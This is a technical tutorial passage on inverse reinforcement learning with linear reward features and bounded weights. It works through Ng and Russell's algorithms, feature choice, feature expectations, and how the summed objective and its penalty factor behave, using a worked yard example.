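# Inverse reinforcement learning with linear reward features and bounded weights

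## The problem and the method in outline

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) set out three algorithms for the inverse problem. They intended them for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, maximises. In two of the three algorithms, the reward is a weighted sum of known measurements of the situation, so the task is to find the weights.

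Driving shows why it is useful to learn a reward from demonstrations. A driver weighs speed against following distance, lane changes, pedestrians and the kerb. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they drive competently but could not confidently specify the weights. In practice, engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Copying a driver's recorded path is of little use on the next trip, because the traffic will be different. More generally, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a slight change in how the environment responds to actions can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies.

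The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. Transition probabilities give the chance that this action leads to each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. The reward function gives a number R(s) for each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t times its face value. A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. Its value from a starting state s_0 is the total discounted reward it collects on average:

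V^π(s_0) = E[R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + γ²R(s_2) + …]

For instance, if γ = 0.9 and the reward is 1 in every state, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

Inverse reinforcement learning keeps all of this except R. Instead, the observer has seen the behaviour of an agent, called the expert, and takes it to be optimal or nearly so. The observer may know the expert's whole policy or may have only trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward function that best explains the policy or the trajectories.

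Stated this way, the problem has too many solutions. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The same is true of any constant reward c, which gives every policy a value of c/(1 − γ). A constant reward is therefore consistent with anything the expert does.

### The optimality condition for finite state spaces

For a finite number of states, Ng and Russell's paper gives a single condition that characterises exactly which rewards make the expert's policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025) derives it in a few lines. The actions are relabelled so that the expert's action is called a1 in every state. R is a list with one reward per state, V is the matching list of values under the expert's policy, and P_a is the table whose row for each state holds the transition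 probabilities under action a.

The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next, so V = R + γP_a1V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is below 1. Each of its entries is the expected discounted number of visits to one state when the expert starts from another.

Now let the expert consider departing from the policy for one step. The reward of the current state is the same whatever the action, so only the value of the next state matters. The policy is optimal exactly when no such one-step departure pays, which means P_a1V ≥ P_aV, row by row, for every other action a. Substituting the expression for V gives

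(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1.

In every state, the expert's action leads to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to, if the expert's policy is followed afterwards. With N states and k actions, this gives N(k − 1) inequalities, each linear in the unknown rewards.

In an example with two rooms, A and B, the agent can choose from either room which one to be in at the next step, and the expert always chooses A. When the matrices are multiplied out, the discount factor cancels and the inequalities for both rooms reduce to R(A) ≥ R(B). Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfy this inequality, as do 0.001 and 0, −3 and −100, 5 and 5, and 0 and 0.

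Those last two pairs satisfy the condition only because it allows equality. Equality means a tie, so the expert's policy is optimal but other policies are too. Dong and Wang (2024) state in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inequalities hold strictly if and only if the expert's policy is the unique optimum. Secondary accounts sometimes blur this distinction. Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the condition as necessary and sufficient for a unique optimum, but then lists the zero reward among its solutions. These claims contradict each other, because no policy is uniquely optimal under the zero reward.

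Requiring the inequalities to be strict rules out constant rewards but little else. Vaidyanath notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the original paper, that rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. Multiplying every reward by 0.001 does not change the sign of any inequality, so if rewards of 1 and 0 pass for the two rooms, 0.001 and 0 also pass.

For some experts, the strict version also has no solution. If the expert in the two rooms stays in whichever one it starts in, A must be worth at least as much as B and B at least as much as A, so their rewards must be equal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort all finite problems into three regimes: no non-zero reward makes the expert optimal; some do, but the expert always ties with another policy; or infinitely many do, and the expert is strictly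 best under some of them. Taken literally, the first regime is empty, because a non-zero constant reward satisfies every inequality in every problem. The nearest case is an expert like the one who never moves, for whom only a constant reward works. Their warning about ties seems sound, though, because an observer who estimates the transition probabilities from data will get them slightly wrong, and a slight error is enough to break a tie in either direction, so no finite amount of data guarantees the right answer.

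### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A separate reward for every state is workable for a small grid and hopeless for a car, whose position and speed vary continuously. The remedy is to restrict the form of the reward:

R(s) = α_1φ_1(s) + α_2φ_2(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

Each φ_i is a feature, a known function of the state that measures one thing the reward may depend on, such as whether the car has just hit another car or is in the middle lane. Each α_i is a weight, an unknown number. The designer supplies the features and the method supplies the weights. (Older papers call the features basis functions, and many papers write w_i for the weights.)

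This form makes the value of a policy very simple. Abbeel and Ng give the derivation, which uses nothing beyond the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Write α for the list of weights and φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s. Then

E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ_t γ^t α·φ(s_t)] = α·E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)] = α·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)] contains the feature expectations of policy π. Each entry is the expected discounted sum of one feature over the states visited under the policy. The policy's value is the dot product of the weights and this vector.

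A policy's value now depends on the policy only through d numbers, its feature expectations. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every choice of weights. Value is also linear in the weights, so a search for good weights can use linear programming, a fast standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

Feature expectations are also easy to estimate. Given m trajectories, one adds up the discounted feature values along each and averages the totals, without needing to know the expert's policy or the reward. Real trajectories are finite, but discounting limits the error from cutting them off. For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng give the trajectory length needed to keep this error at or below a chosen level. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1 per feature, their formula gives just under 700 steps.

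### Three algorithms

Ng and Russell's three algorithms differ in what the observer knows and in the form of the reward. The first takes a finite set of states and a fully known policy, and assigns a reward to every state. Among the reward assignments that make the expert's policy optimal, it chooses the one that maximizes the total gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best action, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The second also takes a fully known policy but uses a linear reward so that it can handle infinitely many states. It compares the expert's action with the alternatives at a large finite sample of those states. The third also uses a linear reward but needs only sampled trajectories. It compares the value of the expert's whole policy from the start with the values of other policies.

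Zhu and colleagues recently tested the first method under good conditions, on a 16 by 16 grid with the optimal policy supplied in full. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and a random action replaced its choice a tenth of the time. The cosine similarity between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.85. This measure is 1 for identical directions and around 0 for a random guess. The best policy under the recovered reward chose the true optimal action in 94 per cent of the cells. They also derive how heavy the size penalty must be before the zero reward becomes the best answer again, so the term meant to keep rewards simple can bring back the degenerate solution.

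The third algorithm is the one suited to recorded behaviour, and it needs less knowledge but more computation. According to Vaidyanath's review, the observer needs no explicit table of transition probabilities, but must be able to simulate trajectories under any policy and must have a solver that finds an optimal policy for any given reward. The algorithm also assumes a single start state, which does not limit the method because one can add a dummy state that leads at random to the real starting points. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mistakenly includes the expert's rewards in what the observer sees, which would leave little to infer.

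The procedure runs as follows. A comparison policy is any policy other than the expert's against which the method scores the expert.

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the recorded trajectories. Pick a random policy as the first comparison policy, simulate it, and estimate its feature expectations too.
2. Use linear programming to find the weights, each between −1 and 1, that maximise the expert's advantage in value, added up over all the comparison policies, with any shortfall counted double.
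3. Put these weights into the reward function and have the solver find an optimal policy for it.
4. Simulate this new policy, estimate its feature expectations, and add it to the comparison policies.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the reward looks satisfactory or after a set number of rounds.

### The yard example

A small example lets us follow each of these steps by hand. A robot has to cross a yard by one of four routes. Three features count its steps on road, on grass and through a puddle. There is no discounting, but the totals stay finite because every route ends. Nothing in the yard is random, so a route's feature expectations are just its step counts.

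The expert walks six steps on the road. The true weights are −0.1 for a road step, −0.5 for a grass step and −0.4 for a puddle step, so every step lowers the total reward and the best route is the one that lowers it least. The person running the method knows the step counts and the expert's choice but not these weights.

| Route | Road | Grass | Puddle | Value under the true weights | Expert's counts minus this route's |
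|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | |
| Grass route | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1.2 | (4, −2, 0) |
| Puddle route | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | (2, 0, −1) |
| Long road | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | (−4, 0, 0) |

Each value is the sum of the feature counts multiplied by their weights. For example, the grass route's value is 2 × (−0.1) + 2 × (−0.5) = −1.2. The expert's value of −0.6 is the highest of the four, so the expert is optimal, as the method assumes.

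The last column lists the difference vector Δ_j for each comparison policy j, which is the expert's feature expectations minus that policy's. The dot product of the weights and Δ_j directly gives the expert's advantage over policy j. For the grass route, this is 4 × (−0.1) + (−2) × (−0.5) = 0.6, the same as −0.6 − (−1.2).

Abbeel and Ng point out that if a policy picks randomly between two others once, at the start, its feature expectations are the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of picking each. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the grass route and the long road collects (6, 1, 0) on average, which is worth −1.1.

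The zero reward is a problem in the yard, as it is elsewhere, because weights of (0, 0, 0) give all four routes a value of zero and so make the expert's choice optimal. Other constant rewards don't make it optimal here, because the routes differ in length and there is no discounted infinite future to even out their totals. The four-step grass route is best if every step has the same negative reward, and the ten-step long road is best if every step has the same positive reward.

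## Choosing the features

The designer must choose the features before the method starts, and this choice limits which rewards the method can return. It rules out more rewards than either the expert's behaviour or the bounds on the weights does.

### How the features confine the reward

With N states, a reward function is a list of N numbers, or a point in N-dimensional space. To write it in terms of d features, let Φ be a table with one row per state and one column per feature. Then R = Φα, so every reward the method can return is a weighted sum of the d columns. These sums form a subspace with at most d dimensions. (It has exactly d if no column is a weighted sum of the others.)

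The two rooms from the previous section show how much this narrows the possible rewards. The expert always chose room A, which implied only that R(A) ≥ R(B). Half of all possible pairs of rewards satisfy this. If the only feature is the distance from the door, which is 1 in A and 2 in B, the rewards must be α and 2α. These pairs all lie on one line, and the expert's choice requires α to be zero or negative. If the feature has the same value in both rooms, their rewards are equal, and no weight can make A better than B. In general, two states with the same feature values get the same reward under every choice of weights.

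Choosing the features reduces the space of possible rewards from N dimensions to d. This excludes almost all rewards before any demonstrations are observed, and no number of demonstrations can recover them. The expert's behaviour restricts the reward much less. Each inequality excludes the rewards on one side of a hyperplane, but the remaining region usually has as many dimensions as before.

The reward has to be linear only in the weights, so a feature can be any function of the state, including a nonlinear one such as a square, a product or a threshold. Suppose the robot in the yard is penalized for puddle steps only after dark. No weight on puddle steps can express this, but a fourth feature that counts puddle steps after dark can.

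At one extreme, the designer supplies a separate feature for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The weights are then the rewards of the individual states, and the features place no restriction on them. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, treat the number of features as a measure of how much the learner already knows about the reward. They require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. With a single feature, the weight must therefore be 1, so the feature is the reward and the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. With one feature for every state-action pair, the learner knows essentially nothing about which policies are better.

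This reading depends on the signs of the weights. If no weight can be negative, a state that scores at least as high as another on every feature must also have at least as high a reward, so the features also carry information about what is good. A designer who is sure that stepping on any surface in the yard lowers the robot's reward can build this in by using negative step counts as features. Syed and colleagues point out that anyone who doesn't want to assume the signs can add the negative of each feature to the list, which at most doubles its length. Ng and Russell's bounds allow weights of either sign, so even a single feature leaves something to learn, namely whether the expert seeks or avoids it.

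### What to measure

The continuous test problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* is the mountain car, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 for each step until the car reaches the goal. Ng and Russell used 26 features, each a bell-shaped bump, with centres evenly spaced along the track. They divided position and velocity into 120 intervals each, so a separate reward for every combination would have meant 14,400 unknown numbers instead of 26.

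A weighted sum of bumps is a smooth curve over position. It can come close to the true reward, which depends only on whether the car has reached the goal, but it blurs the jump at the goal over roughly the width of a bump. It cannot depend on velocity. The features suit the problem only because Ng and Russell knew the true reward when they designed the test. If the expert had also disliked high speed, no choice of the 26 weights could have expressed that, and the method could have accounted for the slower driving only through rewards for being in particular places.

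Baimukashev, Kyrki and Alcan (2024) say that in continuous state spaces, state variables such as position and velocity are not rich enough to serve as the only features. For example, if the only feature is position x, the reward is αx, which is highest at one end of the track or the other, so no weight makes it peak in the middle. If x² is added as a second feature, weights of 1 on x and −1 on x² give the reward x − x², which peaks at x = 0.5. The squared feature also lets the method distinguish an expert that stays at zero from one that swings evenly between −1 and 1, even though both have the same average position.

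Some things an expert cares about are not in the state. A driver may dislike braking hard, but the same position and speed can occur with or without the brake. Features of the state and action together, φ(s, a), can capture such preferences, and Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithms work just as well with these. Adding a little history to the state sometimes has the same effect. For example, if the state includes the previous lane, a feature of the state can record a lane change.

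Features of actions give the reward more freedom, but they can also make it less useful when the transitions change. In the extreme case, there is one feature per state–action pair. Assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and give a weight of 1 to each action that the expert takes and 0 to every other. The expert earns 1 at every step and any other behavior earns less, so the expert is uniquely optimal. This works in every problem, even for the expert in the two rooms who never moves, for whom no reward on states alone was better than a constant. But the reward only restates what the expert did. If the transitions change so that the old actions lead somewhere bad, those actions will still be optimal under this reward.

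### How finely to divide it

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm, a variant of Ng and Russell's third algorithm that uses a different score, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and used one feature per region, equal to 1 inside it and 0 outside. Each region's true reward was zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive number otherwise, so about six regions in a typical grid had a reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its actions produced a random move instead.

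The true reward was constant within each region, so this division was exactly right. Blocks of 8 by 8 cells would have given 256 features. The true reward would still have been in the subspace, but there would have been four times as many weights to learn, which would have required more data. Blocks of 32 by 32 cells would have given only 16 features, each covering four regions. No choice of weights could then have rewarded one of the four regions without the other three, so the true reward would have been impossible to learn.

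The experiment also shows that a reward can often use a coarser division than a policy can. Abbeel and Ng tested two simple ways of copying the expert with the same 64 regions. One chose each action as often as the expert had in that region, and the other always took the expert's most common action there. Neither matched the expert's performance, however many trajectories it had. All 256 cells in a region have the same reward, but the best direction to move depends on where in the region the agent is, so a rule that treats the cells alike cannot be optimal. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) similarly conclude from theory that, computation aside, inverse reinforcement learning is preferable to direct copying when a few features suffice for the reward but the policy is hard to write down.

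### Redundant features

A feature is redundant if it is a weighted sum of the others. It doesn't enlarge the subspace the features span, so it doesn't change which rewards are possible in principle, but it makes the individual weights ambiguous.

If the designer in the yard example adds a fourth feature, the total number of steps, it will always equal the sum of the other three counts, because each step is on road, on grass or through a puddle. Adding any constant c to the weight on total steps and subtracting c from each of the other three weights then leaves the reward for every step unchanged. Each step gains c through the total and loses c through its road, grass or puddle count.

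| c | Road | Grass | Puddle | Total steps | Reward for a grass step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

All four rows give the expert's route a value of −0.6 and the puddle route a value of −0.8. In the third row, for example, the puddle route is worth 4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 5 × (−0.5) = −0.8. Yet someone reading that row's weights one at a time would think that the robot is rewarded for entering puddles and not penalized for crossing grass. Any c from −1 to 0.5 keeps all four weights between −1 and 1. The method scores weights only by the values they give to policies, so all four rows score the same and the solver may return any of them.

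The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour in this yard, but it matters if the relation between the features no longer holds. Suppose the robot moves to a yard that also has gravel, which none of the three surface features counts. A gravel step then adds only to the total, so its reward is c. This reward is zero under the first row. Under the third, a gravel step is as bad as a grass step, and under the last, the robot gains by walking on gravel for as long as it can. The four rows are equivalent in the first yard, so no demonstration there could show which one to use in the second.

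Adding a redundant feature also widens the range of rewards that the bounded weights allow. The minimum reward for a step on grass is −1 with three features but −2 with the fourth, because the weights on grass and on total steps can both be −1.

A related ambiguity appears in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. They used 15 features, five for the car's place on the highway (three lanes and the verge on either side) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. The car is always in exactly one of the five places, so those five features add up to 1. Adding a constant to all five weights therefore adds the same constant to the reward of every state. This changes the reward function but not how policies rank, because the drive, unlike the routes across the yard, has no end.

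Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights they found generally make intuitive sense. For a driver who avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, they point to negative rewards for driving off the road and a larger positive reward for the right lane than for the other lanes. The weights were −0.0439 and −0.0035 for the left and right verges, 0.0077 and 0.0078 for the left and middle lanes, and 0.0318 for the right lane. Adding 0.05 to all five makes them all positive without changing the best policy, and the right lane still has the highest weight and the left verge the lowest. So only the differences between these weights are informative, not their signs.

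Two features can be different functions of the state even though their expected values vary together across all the policies the agent could follow. The designer cannot detect this from the list of features alone and needs a rank test on the feature expectations.

### What unnecessary features cost

A feature that the expert doesn't care about is less of a problem in principle, because its correct weight is zero and the true reward stays in the subspace. But the method still has to learn from data that the weight is zero. Abbeel and Ng measured the effect of this extra learning on their grid by running the algorithm once with all 64 region features and once with only the features for regions with a non-zero reward. The second version still had to learn how large each reward was.

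The experiment varied the number of expert trajectories and recorded the value of the best policy the algorithm found, averaged over 20 grids. With all 64 features, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the copying methods needed. With only the rewarded features, it needed fewer still. No designer would know in practice exactly which features are rewarded, so the difference between the two results is the most that perfect feature selection could have gained on these grids. The comparison tests only the effect of surplus features, since both lists contained everything the expert cared about.

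Theory gives a rough idea of how the cost grows. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm's policy falls short of the expert's value by no more than ε if the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ 2d / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2d/δ)

With γ = 0.99, as in the grid experiment, no policy can be worth more than 100. If we allow a shortfall of 10 and set δ to 0.05, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories for 64 features and about 6,600 for six. Both numbers are far higher than the experiment required, because the formula covers the worst case. The ratio between them, about 15 to 1, comes mostly from the factor d.

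Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find the same dependence in a newer version of the problem, in which the expert chooses at random but favours better actions. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward is linear in the features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of trajectories. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many demonstrations for the same error. The proof assumes that no features are redundant, but they say it extends to redundant features if one ignores the directions in which the weights can change without affecting behaviour.

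A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should usually include it. An unnecessary feature increases the number of demonstrations needed, but no number of demonstrations can make up for a missing feature.

### Selecting and constructing features from data

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng described automatic feature construction and selection as an important open problem. Researchers have since tried to automate part of the designer's work. Some algorithms choose features from a list of candidates, while others build the reward more freely.

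Goodness of fit alone is not enough to choose the features. A longer list of features always fits the expert's behavior at least as well as a shorter list it contains, since the extra weights can be zero. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a four-step procedure that adds a penalty for complexity.

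1. List several candidate sets of features, preferably nested, so that each set contains the one before.
2. For each set, find the weights that best explain the expert. If the expert's policy is optimal, small changes to its parameters should make no difference to its total reward, to a first approximation. The procedure estimates this difference, called the policy gradient, and looks for the weights that bring it closest to zero.
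3. Add a penalty that grows with the number and size of the features in the set and shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories.
4. Choose the set with the lowest total.

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, which also excludes the zero reward. Qu and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated control problem in which the true reward depended on the squares of the state and action. The first of five candidate feature sets held only the state and the action. The second added the squared state, the third added the squared action, and the last two added cubes. In 50 trials with 1,000 trajectories each, the average fit improved up to the third set and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising. The procedure usually chose the correct third set, and occasionally the first or second.

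This was a favourable test, since one of the five candidates was exactly right. The procedure also requires knowing the general form of the expert's policy, which in this problem was a fixed multiple of the state. With few trajectories, the penalty is large and the procedure favours simple sets, so it may drop a feature the expert cares about. The penalty also depends on the features' units, so a distance in centimetres counts as more complex than the same distance in metres.

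Baimukashev and colleagues also select automatically from polynomial features. According to Qu and colleagues, this method uses features of the state but not the action, and doesn't account for the complexity of the reward. In the simulated control problem above, a feature list without actions would have left out half of the true reward.

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Here it favours rewards that change smoothly, so states with similar feature values tend to get similar rewards. The designer still supplies basic measurements, but the algorithm learns how they combine and how relevant each one is to the expert's policy. In the yard, given separate measurements of puddles and darkness, it could in principle learn that puddles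 matter only after dark, even if the designer never thought of combining them. However, the value of a policy is no longer a weighted sum of its feature expectations, so Ng and Russell's linear programme no longer applies.

An algorithm can also derive the features from the expert's behaviour. Metelli (2017) uses the same fact about the policy gradient as Qu and colleagues, but to generate features instead of scoring them. The algorithm constructs a set of features that spans the rewards for which the expert's policy gradient is zero. Among these rewards, it picks the one that penalises departures from the expert's policy most heavily. The designer doesn't have to specify any features, but the gradient of the expert's policy must be computable.

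Metelli tested this on a small taxi problem and two continuous control problems, and reports that policies learned from the recovered reward outperformed both direct copying and policies learned from the true reward. If performance means total true reward, nothing can beat a policy that is optimal for it, so learning from the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum. The result would then show that the recovered reward is easier to learn from, which is useful but doesn't show that it is correct. Generating features this way also means that every reward in the constructed space fits the expert by design, so a good fit is no evidence that the space is the right one.

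Features can also come from a neural network already trained on other data. The network turns a state, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a representation, and each number can serve as a feature. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis explicitly covers both hand-designed and pretrained features. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but d may be much larger with pretrained features. At the rate they derive, a representation with 750 numbers would need about 50 times as many demonstrations as Abbeel and Ng's 15 driving features for the same error. Their results are purely theoretical, and they say that empirical work is still needed to show how the results carry over to practical problems. The individual numbers in a representation also usually have no plain meaning, so the weights on them can still produce a useful policy but reveal little about what the expert wants.

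## Scoring the expert against comparison policies

Once the features are fixed, the method needs one vector of feature expectations for the expert and one for each comparison policy. It can compute all of these vectors before finding any weights.

### Estimating feature expectations

Suppose the only feature is 1 when the car is in the middle lane and 0 otherwise, and we have two four-step recordings of the same driver. The feature is 1, 1, 0, 1 in the first recording and 0, 1, 1, 1 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 1 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 = 2.629 and 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. Their average, 2.534, is a Monte Carlo estimate of the feature expectation, which means it approximates the exact expected value by averaging random samples.

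Fischer also interprets this number as the value the policy would have if the feature were the whole reward. A weight of 0.3 therefore gives the driver an estimated value of 0.3 × 2.534 = 0.76, and a weight of −1 gives −2.534, without going back to the recordings. With more features, one estimated vector can likewise be used to score the driver under every candidate reward, which matters because the search for weights covers infinitely many candidates. The method also simulates each comparison policy only once and keeps its vector for all later rounds.

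The accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of trajectories m. Abbeel and Ng's bound from the previous section, m ≥ 2d / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2d/δ) for d features, follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the chance of a large error in the estimated total falls exponentially with m. The chance that any of the d totals has a large error is at most the sum of their individual chances. Abbeel and Ng choose m so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated total is within ε/(2√d) of the true one, which puts the whole estimated vector within ε/2 of the true vector in Euclidean distance. The other half of ε allows for the gap between the learned policy and the estimate.

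For 15 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,200 trajectories. No policy can be worth more than 10 in this case, so the allowed shortfall, ε, is a tenth of the maximum.

This number is sufficient but not necessary. In their driving experiment, which also had 15 features, Abbeel and Ng estimated the expert's feature expectations from a single trajectory of 1,200 steps, or two minutes of driving. They demonstrated five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible, and report that the algorithm reproduced each qualitatively. The driver who avoided collisions spent 59.8 per cent of the demonstration in the right lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4 per cent there. The match was looser for the left lane, at 13.3 and 9.0 per cent. The experiment shows that useful behaviour can come from far less data than the bound requires, but not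 how large the loss in value was, because there was no true reward to measure against and a person selected each policy by inspection. A long drive also contains many encounters with traffic, although it counts as only one trajectory in the bound.

Part of the slack comes from the proof. With 19,200 trajectories, the proof limits the error in each feature's total to 0.13. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the error in the expert's value is also at most 0.13, well under the 0.5 the proof allows. By Hoeffding's inequality, only about 1,280 trajectories are enough to keep every total within 0.5. The proof uses 15 times as many because it controls the Euclidean distance between vectors, which their algorithm uses to measure progress.

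The bound does not apply directly to Ng and Russell's method. Their box constraint allows each of the 15 weights to be as large as 1, so errors of 0.13 per feature can add up to 1.9 in the expert's value. But the values can also be 15 times as large, so the error is no worse in proportion.

### The summed objective

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes to choose, among the many rewards that fit, one that separates the expert as far as possible from other policies. For recorded trajectories, this means maximising

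Σ_j p(α·Δ_j), with −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 for every weight

where p(x) = x if x is zero or positive and p(x) = 2x if x is negative. As before, α·Δ_j is the expert's advantage over comparison policy j, also called the margin. The function p leaves wins as they are and doubles losses. (Without bounds on the weights there would be no maximum, since doubling every weight doubles the score.)

Each comparison policy divides the space of weights in two. The weights with α·Δ_j = 0 form a plane through the origin, or a hyperplane if there are more than three features. On one side the expert beats policy j, and on the other it loses. In the yard, the long road has the difference vector (−4, 0, 0), so the expert does at least as well when the road weight is zero or negative. For the grass route, with (4, −2, 0), the expert does at least as well when the grass weight is at most twice the road weight. For the puddle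 route, with (2, 0, −1), it does so when the puddle weight is at most twice the road weight. The weights that satisfy all three conditions form a wedge with its tip at the origin. The true weights of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.4 lie inside it, because a grass step and a puddle step each have a larger penalty than two road steps.

The objective penalizes weights that lie outside a half-space but does not exclude them. Vaidyanath explains that Ng and Russell chose a penalty over a strict requirement because the expert may not be optimal under any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Estimation errors can have the same effect. Suppose one comparison policy appears to take slightly more grass steps than the expert and another slightly fewer, with all other counts equal. The expert then scores at least as well as both only if the grass weight is exactly zero. A strict requirement would therefore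 remove grass from the reward because of a small error, regardless of the other comparison policies. With the penalty, the other policies can outweigh the error.

The doubling puts a kink in the objective at zero, but linear programming can still handle it. Since p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, one can introduce an extra unknown z_j for each comparison policy and solve:

maximise z_1 + z_2 + … + z_J

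subject to z_j ≤ α·Δ_j and z_j ≤ 2α·Δ_j for every j, and −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 for every i

J is the number of comparison policies. At the solution, each z_j is as large as its two limits allow, so it equals p(α·Δ_j). The yard example has three weights and three comparison routes, so the programme has six unknowns and twelve inequalities. The construction works for any penalty factor of 1 or more. With a factor below 1, p(x) would be the larger of the two quantities instead of the smaller, and the upper limits on z_j would no longer make it equal p(α·Δ_j).

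A linear programme has no local optima in which the search can get stuck. Zhu and colleagues make a related case for the version in which the observer knows the whole policy. They write that most existing approaches lead to nonconvex problems, which is a drawback where robustness and reproducibility are critical. They restate Ng and Russell's convex formulation for CVXPY, a language for specifying such problems to standard solvers. However, even if a solver reliably finds the reward with the best score, that reward may still be wrong.

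### The true reward fits but does not win

In the yard, the weights with the highest summed score are 0 for road, −1 for grass and −1 for puddle. A fair comparison requires multiplying the true weights by 2, which makes the largest in magnitude −1 without changing any preference. The table also includes a third set of weights, which rewards the robot for every road step.

| Weights (road, grass, puddle) | Margin over grass route | Margin over puddle route | Margin over long road | Summed score |
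|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (−0.2, −1, −0.8), the true weights doubled | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 6 | 3 | −4 | 1 |

Under the true reward, the expert beats every comparison route, yet the true reward scores lower than the winning weights. When no margin is negative, the score is the dot product of the weights and the sum of the difference vectors. That sum is (2, −2, −1) here, meaning that over the three comparisons the expert takes a total of two more road steps, two fewer grass steps and one fewer puddle step than its rivals. Raising the road weight therefore raises the score, even though the expert dislikes road steps. This stops only when the road weight rises above zero, because the expert then starts to lose to the long road, and that loss, which counts double, outweighs the gains in the other comparisons.

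The returned reward puts no penalty on road steps. The expert's route is optimal under it, but so is the ten-step road, and a hundred-step road would be too. A robot trained on this reward would avoid grass and puddles, as the expert does, but would not learn to prefer short routes.

### The penalty factor

Ng and Russell chose the factor of 2 heuristically rather than deriving it, as Choi and Kim (2011) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. Choi and Kim keep the factor when they extend the method to agents that cannot see the full state.

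The result in the yard depends on the penalty factor c. Raising the road weight by a small amount h from the winning weights increases the expert's margin over the grass route by 4h and over the puddle route by 2h, but puts the expert behind the long road by 4h. The score therefore changes by 6h − 4ch. This is negative when c = 2, so the road weight stays at zero. If c is less than 1.5, the change is positive all the way to the upper bound, and the best weights become (1, −1, −1).

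Under those weights, the expert's six road steps are worth 6 and the long road's ten are worth 10. The method would return a reward under which the expert's behaviour is not optimal, even though many weights in the box, including the true ones, make it optimal. With no extra penalty (c = 1), the wrong weights score 5 and the consistent ones 3.

### Duplicated comparison policies

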